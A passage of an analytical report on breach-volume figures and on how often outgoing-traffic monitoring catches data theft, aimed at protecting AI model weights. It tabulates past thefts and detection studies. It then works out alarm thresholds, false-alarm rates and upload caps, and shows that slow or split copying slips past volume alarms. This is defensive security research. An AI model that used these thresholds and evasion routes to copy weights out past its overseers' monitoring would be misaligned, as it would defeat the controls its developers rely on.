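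The Shanghai police case is older and has been checked more. In mid-2022 someone calling himself ChinaDan advertised 23 terabytes of police data on a billion Chinese citizens. *China collects so much information on its citizens* (McGregor, 2022) reports that CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* verified a few dozen of the 750,000 entries the seller released. Suppose they checked 30 at random and all were genuine. If a tenth of the released entries had been fake, the chance of that result would have been about 4%, so most of the released entries were probably real. But this is weak evidence about the rest of the data, because the seller chose what to release.

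The claimed size is plausible. It comes to 23 kilobytes per person, which is too much for a name and address but reasonable if many entries include police notes. The Chinese government barely acknowledged the theft and censored discussion of it, so there is no official figure to compare with the claim. The data had also reportedly been circulating for more than a year before the sale, so the date of the advertisement is weak evidence of when the theft happened.

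Old data often reappears as new. According to Security Boulevard (2026), SpyCloud found that 51% of the records in the password lists criminals trade overlapped with data that malware had already stolen. Adding up the volumes that sellers advertise in a year would therefore count some thefts several times. AhnLab, a South Korean security company that follows such advertisements, warns in its *March 2026 Dark Web Breach Trends Report* (2026) that it cannot fully verify some of their contents.

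Discord, the chat service on which Teixeira shared his documents, disputed its extortionists' figures. In October 2025 it disclosed that thieves had reached its customer-support records through an outside company. ShinyHunters claimed responsibility, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The thieves claimed to have taken 1.6 terabytes of data and 2.1 million photographs of identity documents. Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had such photographs exposed, and that the larger numbers were wrong and part of an attempt to extort payment.

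The thieves' count of 2.1 million photographs is 30 times Discord's count of 70,000 affected users, although some users may have sent several photographs. The thieves also claimed to have taken 1.6 terabytes, while Discord's public reply gave no volume. That volume would average 23 megabytes per user, which is a lot for pictures of a passport or driving licence, but under a megabyte per photograph, which is normal. However, the thieves supplied both the volume and the photograph count, so the match does not confirm either number. Support records also contain many other attachments, so photographs may not account for all of the data.

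### How far thieves exaggerate

No study appears to have compared the volumes that extortion gangs claim with what later came out, across a large number of cases. Five of the thefts described earlier allow a rough comparison:

| Victim | Thieves' claim | Later published or reported by the victim | Claim divided by later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genea | About 700 GB | 940.7 GB | 0.7 |
| Samsung | About 190 GB | About 190 GB | 1 |
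| South Staffordshire | 5.5 TB | 4.1 TB | 1.3 |
| Nvidia | 1 TB | About 150 GB | 7 |
| Sony Pictures | 100 TB | About 220 GB | 450 |

Three of the five claims were close to the later figure. The ratios for South Staffordshire, Nvidia and Sony are upper limits on the exaggeration, because the gangs may have stolen more than they published. Five cases are too few for an average, and they exclude every gang that invented a theft and had nothing to publish. But they suggest that discounting all claims by a fixed factor would be a mistake. A ransomware gang that expects to publish the stolen files is less able to lie about the volume than someone who never has to show them.

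### What the law makes victims report

Victims could naturally provide better figures, but laws seldom require them to report how much data was taken. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell its regulator, where possible, the approximate number of people and of records affected. In the US, Texas requires organisations to report the number of Texans affected if there are at least 250. California requires them to send residents a notice describing the types of information involved, and to give the state's attorney general a copy if more than 500 residents receive it.

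The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies listed on US stock markets to describe a cybersecurity incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They don't have to report the number of people affected or the volume of data stolen. A company could give a volume when it describes the scope, but it may also describe the scope in words.

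Public statements follow the same pattern. After ShinyHunters broke into Instructure, the maker of the Canvas teaching platform, in 2026, the company described the stolen data by type, such as names, student numbers and messages (Krebs on Security, *Canvas Breach Disrupts Schools & Colleges Nationwide*). *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* (Haslam, 2026) reported in November 2026 that intruders might have stolen the details of more than 4,000 users of Fugaku, a research supercomputer. At a kilobyte per user, these details would take up about 4 megabytes. The number of users doesn't show whether research data, which on a supercomputer could be many terabytes, was also stolen.

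If a thief took only an AI company's model weights, there might be no affected residents to count, and the state laws and the GDPR might not require any notice. A listed company would have to tell investors about a material theft, but not how many bytes were taken. Anyone hoping to learn how much data was taken in future thefts of weights, and how fast, would depend on what the developer chose to publish.

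### When victims report too little

Some victims do not know what they lost, and some dispute that they lost anything. In early 2026 the news site Cybernews reported an exposed database that it linked to IDMerit, an identity-verification company. IDMerit found no exposure in its own systems but said that connections to "independent data sources" could have been open. SpyCloud later obtained what appears to be the same data, including 192 million records with Mexican addresses and 103 million with American ones, and traced it to an internet address that two of IDMerit's domains had pointed to. IDMerit's statement may be accurate about the systems it considered its own, but an estimate based on that statement would have put the loss at zero.

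Even an honest count can be much too low. In December 2016 Yahoo announced that thieves had taken data from more than a billion accounts in August 2013. In October 2017 it raised the number to three billion, which was every account it had at the time of the theft. Yahoo had learned of the theft from files that the police gave it, and had been unable to identify the intrusion behind it. If the thieves took a kilobyte per account, the correction would raise the volume from about one terabyte to three.

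Okta, which manages logins for other companies, made a larger correction in 2023. It first reported that an intruder in its customer-support system had taken files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. In late November it announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used that system.

Okta found the mistake by comparing file sizes. To see what was in the reports the intruder ran, its investigators had recreated them, and one copy was smaller than the download recorded in Okta's logs. The investigators had left on a filter that the intruder had not used. Without the filter, the report's size was much closer to the logged size. Okta could correct its count of people because it had logged the size of the download. Yahoo apparently could not make the same kind of correction for its 2013 breach.

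Upward revisions are common because a victim usually starts with the files it can prove the thief took, and adds more as the investigation continues. Capita's count of those affected grew this way. Extortionists tend to start from everything they could see. Early in an investigation, the true volume is therefore often between the two figures, and the victim's figure may take a year or more to settle.

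### Compressed sizes and files that nobody copied

Compression can give one theft two correct volumes, the compressed size and the unpacked size. Headlines about Microsoft's source code used the unpacked size of 37 gigabytes, but the compressed archive was 9 gigabytes. If Lapsus$ compressed the code before downloading it, an alarm set at 20 gigabytes would not have gone off, although the published figure suggests that it would have. The compressed size is the right one for judging whether an alarm would have detected the theft, but the unpacked size is usually a better measure of what the victim lost.

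Inconsistent units add a smaller error. Some software counts a terabyte as 2^40 bytes, which is 10% more than a trillion. For petabytes the difference is nearly 13%.

Counting all the data a thief could reach as stolen causes much larger errors. Even official figures can contain this mistake, and those for Snowden's documents and for Vault 7 may both include files that the thief never took. A report's wording can help show what was counted. "Had access to", "exposed" and "may have been affected" all describe data within the thief's reach, and only "copied", "downloaded" or "transferred" describe data that was taken.

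### Grading a figure

Five checks catch most of these errors:

1. Find whoever first produced the figure, and grade it as logged, reconstructed or claimed. Twenty articles that repeat one source count as one.
2. Establish whether it describes data that left or data within reach, and whether it is a compressed size.
3. Divide it by the transfer window, and by the number of files or people. Reject it if the result is impossible or absurd.
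4. Treat any published archive as a minimum, once somebody has examined it and found it genuine.
5. Look for later revisions, and give a range if the evidence doesn't support a single number.

The British Library's figure of 440 gigabytes is well supported. Jisc recorded it as outgoing traffic on equipment that the gang could not reach, and the transfer rate is realistic. It is therefore more useful than the Library's figure of 600 gigabytes of stolen documents for judging whether an alarm would have gone off.

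No log of the South Staffordshire transfer is public, but the files on the dark web give a believable minimum, and the gang's claim gives an upper figure. A fair entry for the volume would be "4.1 to 5.5 terabytes, reconstructed", with a note that less data may have crossed the network if the gang compressed the files.

The 195 terabytes reported for the LiteLLM theft fails the third check because the average file would be implausibly large. The size of Hudson Rock's archive, 153 gigabytes, is the figure to use until someone describes a larger collection in detail.

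## How often monitoring of outgoing volume caught the theft

Of the 20 thefts in the table below, only the 2026 theft from the European Commission is publicly known to have triggered an alert on traffic volume. This is weak evidence that volume monitoring works poorly, because in half of the cases nobody has published whether the victim was monitoring outgoing volume.

| Theft | Volume and grade | Transfer window | Average rate (Mbit/s) | What revealed the theft | Outgoing volume watched? |
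|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | None published | Up to 2 months | Unknown | Malware's certificate | Not known |
| Equifax | None published | 76 days | Unknown | Repaired traffic inspection | Not known |
| SingHealth | None published | Up to 3 weeks | Unknown | Odd database queries | Not known |
| French tax administration | None published | Up to 13 days (second set) | Unknown | Thief's forum post | No |
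| British Library | 440 GB, logged | Up to 6 hours | At least 160 | Traffic records, after the attack | Recorded only |
| Capita | 973 GB, reconstructed | Up to 1 day | At least 90 | Not stated | Not known |
| Genea | 940.7 GB, probably logged | Up to 1 day | At least 87 | "Suspicious activity" | Not known |
| Medibank | 520 GB, basis unclear | About 49 days | About 1 | Traffic volumes, after the theft | Apparently not |
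| South Staffordshire | 4.1 TB, reconstructed | Up to 70 days | At least 5 | Ransom note | Hardly |
| Capital One | 30 GB, basis unclear | About 1 day | About 3 | Stranger's email | Not known |
| European Commission | 91.7 GB compressed, reconstructed | Up to 6 days | At least 1.4 | Three alerts, one on traffic | Yes |
| Manning's cables | 1.6 GB, reconstructed | Unknown | – | Informant | Left on portable media |
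| Snowden | No total in bytes | About 10 months | Unknown | News reports | Yes, inside the network |
| Vault 7 | 180 GB to 34 TB, reconstructed | Unknown | Unknown | WikiLeaks' announcement | No |
| APT1's largest theft | 6.5 TB compressed, basis unclear | 10 months | 2 | Not stated | Not known |
| US Navy contractor | 614 GB, basis unclear | Up to 2 months | At least 1 | Not stated | Not known |
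| Bulgaria | At least 130 GB, basis unclear | About 5 years | 0.007 | New monitoring system | Not known |
| Sony Pictures | 220 GB, reconstructed | Up to 60 days | At least 0.3 | Thieves' message | Recorded only |
| Microsoft | 37 GB unpacked, reconstructed | Unknown | Unknown | Threat intelligence, then the thieves' boast | Not known |
| Levandowski | 9.7 GB, probably logged | Up to 8 hours | – | Misaddressed email | Left on a drive |

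Only the Commission and the NSA clearly had working alerts on traffic. The Commission's alerts triggered, perhaps after the data had left, but the NSA's did not trigger while Snowden was copying data. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate.

### Why the thefts got through

Some victims did not monitor the systems involved in the theft. South Staffordshire's security team monitored 5% of its systems, the CIA did not monitor users on DevLAN, and the French tax administration did not monitor the portal that the thief used.

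Other victims had monitoring that could not detect the theft. Equifax's monitoring device let encrypted traffic through uninspected, and Sony had left 149 devices unmonitored for months. An intruder who controls a router, as in the Salt Typhoon campaign, may be able to hide traffic from the victim's counters.

Staff at Capita and Medibank did not deal with other kinds of alert in time, and an alert on outgoing volume would probably have gone to the same people.

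Snowden's copying looked like part of his normal work. The average transfer rates of APT1's largest theft and the Bulgarian theft would also be too low to stand out in a large organisation's traffic, though either thief may have taken the data in faster bursts.

Finally, some data never crossed the boundary a monitor would have watched. Manning and Levandowski used portable media, the Capital One thief took files from a cloud provider's data centre, and the LLaMA weights leaked after Meta sent them to researchers.

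An AI developer can use money and staff to fix monitoring that is missing, cannot inspect the traffic, or raises alarms that nobody answers. Slow copying and copying by another route are harder to address, because an alarm on outgoing volume can miss them even when it works perfectly.

### Thefts that volume did reveal

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, noticed an unusually large volume of data leaving its network on 18 April 2025, according to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach* (2025). Intruders had been on its servers since August 2021. Investigators put the loss at 9.82 gigabytes, including nearly 27 million subscriber identification numbers.

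A theft this small would be hard to see in a carrier's total traffic, so SK Telecom was probably measuring close to the server that held the records. The published accounts do not say where it measured or whether a person or a program noticed the theft.

The privacy regulator found that the intruders took the data from the subscriber database that same day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025). The company therefore noticed within hours, but a one-gigabit-per-second line can carry 9.82 gigabytes in 79 seconds. The company told the regulator four days later, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025). Neither newspaper reports that the company cut the transfer short.

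SK Telecom caught this theft by monitoring outgoing volume, though it had neglected other warnings. The regulator found that the company had not monitored the logs of its intrusion-detection system. In February 2022 SK Telecom had confirmed that hackers had reached the subscriber database, but it did not check for abnormal communications or more malware.

Earlier thefts may have gone undetected, however. The Korea Times (2025) reported that firewall records showed no leak from two other infected servers between 3 December 2024 and 24 April 2025. Investigators could not tell whether data had left those servers in the two and a half years before that.

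JSTOR, a digital library that licenses academic journals to universities, had more mixed results in 2010. According to MIT's *Report to the President*, someone on the university's network downloaded more than 450,000 articles between 5 p.m. on 25 September and 4 a.m. the next day. The traffic overloaded a JSTOR server, and engineers blocked the downloader's address, then a range of addresses. When the downloading resumed on 9 October, they cut off all of MIT after about 8,000 articles.

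JSTOR restored access three days later, confident that it could catch the next attempt as quickly. In late November the downloader returned with a slower method, and JSTOR's monitoring missed it for about a month. By 6 January 2011 this last round had passed 4.3 million downloads. The average rate was roughly 4,500 an hour, a ninth of the rate in September, but the round yielded nearly ten times as many articles as September's.

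The response also failed after JSTOR noticed the slower downloads on 26 December. JSTOR blocked one range of IP addresses and sent meaningless files to the address it was watching, but the laptop was also using an address outside that range. MIT's library staff were on unpaid leave and did not read JSTOR's emails until 3 January. The next morning a network engineer found the laptop under a cardboard box in a basement closet, and police arrested the programmer Aaron Swartz two days later.

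JSTOR's terms forbade automated copying, but any computer on MIT's network could use the service, so whether this was theft is open to dispute. The case is still good evidence about monitoring, because JSTOR caught the fast downloads within hours but missed slow ones by the same person for a month.

### Why successes rarely become public

A company that stops a theft early has little to report. SK Telecom's case is public because the data got out. JSTOR's quick reaction on 9 October is publicly known only because the later downloads led to an arrest and an inquiry.

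Public cases could make volume alarms look much less effective than they are. Suppose thieves attempt 100 large thefts. Alarms stop 60, 20 succeed and later come to light, and 20 succeed and are never noticed. If companies disclose only one of the 60 stopped thefts but all 20 of the known successful ones, alarms will appear to have stopped about 5% of thefts (1 of 21), when they actually stopped 60%.

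But unnoticed thefts are also missing from the public record. If there were 1,000 unnoticed thefts instead of 20, outsiders would see the same 21 cases, and monitoring's true success rate would be below 6%.

### Who discovers intrusions

Mandiant reports who first found evidence of the intrusions it investigated in 2025:

| Cases | The organisation | An outsider | The attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
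| All investigations | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware | 41% | 15% | 44% |

In 2024, organisations and outsiders each discovered 43% of the intrusions, so organisations seem to be getting better at finding intruders themselves. The change in the mix of cases could explain some of the improvement.

The 52% covers any internal evidence of malicious activity, such as an antivirus alert before the theft or a strange login months afterwards. Mandiant does not report how often that evidence was outgoing volume. Victims discovered at most 52% of Mandiant's cases through their own volume monitoring, and probably far fewer.

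### Controlled tests

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing cases by staging the thefts themselves. *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection* (Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2016) used five months of traffic records from a real network of about 10,000 machines. Each day, its program counted the bytes each machine uploaded, the connections it made and the outside addresses it contacted.

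The program scored each machine on how much it differed from the rest of the network and how much it had changed from its own median over the previous two weeks. It also scored how unusual the change was, since sending more bytes to fewer addresses, for example, is rare. It then ranked the machines by combined score so that analysts could start at the top.

The researchers added artificial thefts to the records of quiet, typical and busy machines on each of 140 days. A quiet machine is at the 25th percentile for uploads, and a busy one is at the 95th. The table shows the median rank of the machine with the added theft, where 1 is the most suspicious.

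| Data added in one day | Quiet machine | Typical machine | Busy machine | Typical machine, ranked by bytes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 45 | 117.5 | 225 | 323 |
| 500 MB | 6 | 17 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| 10 GB | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Comparing each machine with its own past clearly helps, but the paper's conclusion that its method would "always" detect a theft of 500 megabytes a day is too strong. On a busy machine the median rank was 48.5, so a team that checked the top 50 would have missed the theft on nearly half the days.

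Each artificial theft also lasted only one day. If a thief copied the same amount every day, the machine's two-week median would rise to include the stolen volume after about eight days, and the daily volume would no longer look unusual. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, because a ranking has a top 50 even when no one is stealing data.

The results are fairly encouraging for model weights. Copying a one-terabyte model at 500 megabytes a day would take five and a half years. To finish in 100 days, a thief would have to copy 10 gigabytes a day, either from one machine or split among several. Sending that much from one machine gave even the busiest machines tested a median rank of seventh.

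*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) tested a different signal, traffic on I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. The first stage wrongly flagged only 0.006% of normal connections, which the paper equates with six to eight alerts an hour, or up to 192 a day.

The second stage of the I2P detector, which separated theft from ordinary browsing, caught 92.85% of the thefts and wrongly flagged 12.57% of the browsing sessions. About two-thirds of the I2P traffic in the test was theft. If theft made up 1% of I2P traffic in practice, about 93% of the second stage's alerts would be false at the same error rates.

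*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) is more closely related to protecting weights. Canale simulated a cloud provider based on Google's published descriptions of its systems, with 200 employees, 166 production machines and 26 types of attack, including theft of model weights. He judged detection methods mainly by how many attacks they found while producing at most ten false alarms a day.

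Thefts that showed up only as unusual volume in a single log went undetected until Canale added a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour. With those baselines, the system found 29 of 39 such thefts, or 74%. A baseline for each hour makes sense because a large read may be normal during a nightly backup but very odd at noon.

Canale describes the simulation as a best case because it logs every layer and normally keeps all the identifiers that connect one log to another. On real login records from a single source, the study's methods detected a team playing the attackers only once within the false-alarm limit. This tested login monitoring more than volume monitoring, but it is a reason to expect a detection rate below 74% in practice.

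### The arithmetic of false alarms

Canale's simplest method, which matched single events against known bad patterns, found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it found 1% of the attacks. False alarms are a major problem because real thefts are rare.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 machines every day with a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of them. It gets ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If a real theft happens once in five years and the test always catches it, analysts will see about 18,250 false alarms for each real alarm. If each false alarm takes half an hour to check, they take up five hours of work a day, and an analyst who has dismissed hundreds of them may well dismiss the real one too.

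If the company applies the same test only to the 20 servers that store an AI model, it gets one false alarm every 50 days, or about 37 for each real theft. A team can investigate every alarm properly.

Steady traffic also makes theft easier to detect, because the threshold for an alarm can be much lower. For example, a busy machine might send an average of 100 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 30 gigabytes, while a quiet server sends an average of 1 gigabyte, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the variation follows a bell curve, a threshold three standard deviations above the average produces false alarms on about 0.1% of days for both. That threshold is 190 gigabytes for the busy machine and 1.6 gigabytes for the quiet server.

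| | Busy machine | Quiet server |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 190 GB a day | 1.6 GB a day |
| Room for a thief on an average day | 90 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Time to copy 1 TB at that rate | 11 days | 4.6 years |

A careful thief would need longer than this in both cases to leave a margin for days when normal traffic is high. Real traffic also has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the thresholds would probably have to be higher.

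Servers that only store weights could resemble the quiet server, but servers that answer customers are less predictable because the amount of text they send varies with demand.

### Alerts and enforced caps

An enforced cap on outgoing bytes stops traffic at the threshold even if nobody responds to an alert. No published account of the thefts in the table mentions such a cap, so those thefts don't show whether the upload limits Greenblatt proposed would work.

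A cap on outgoing volume is useful only if the thief cannot switch it off. JSTOR had something close to a cap, a page that asked users to accept its terms and also limited how fast a program could request articles. The downloader's script skipped the page by adding a short instruction to each request.

For a file as large as a model, an alert and a cap have very different effects. Suppose each of the 20 servers has an alert set at 5 gigabytes a day. A thief using a full one-gigabit line sets it off after 40 seconds but still copies the whole one-terabyte model in two hours and 13 minutes unless somebody intervenes. With a cap of 5 gigabytes a day, copying the model from one server takes 200 days.

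Spreading the copying over all 20 servers would shorten the time to ten days. A combined cap of 25 gigabytes a day for the servers would raise it to 40 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance and left none for legitimate traffic.

False alarms are more disruptive with a cap, because each one interrupts real work. A cap with the same error rate would cut off ten of the 10,000 machines in the earlier example each day, and staff would soon demand exceptions. It would cut off one of the 20 servers every 50 days, which a developer could probably tolerate if another server can take over the work.
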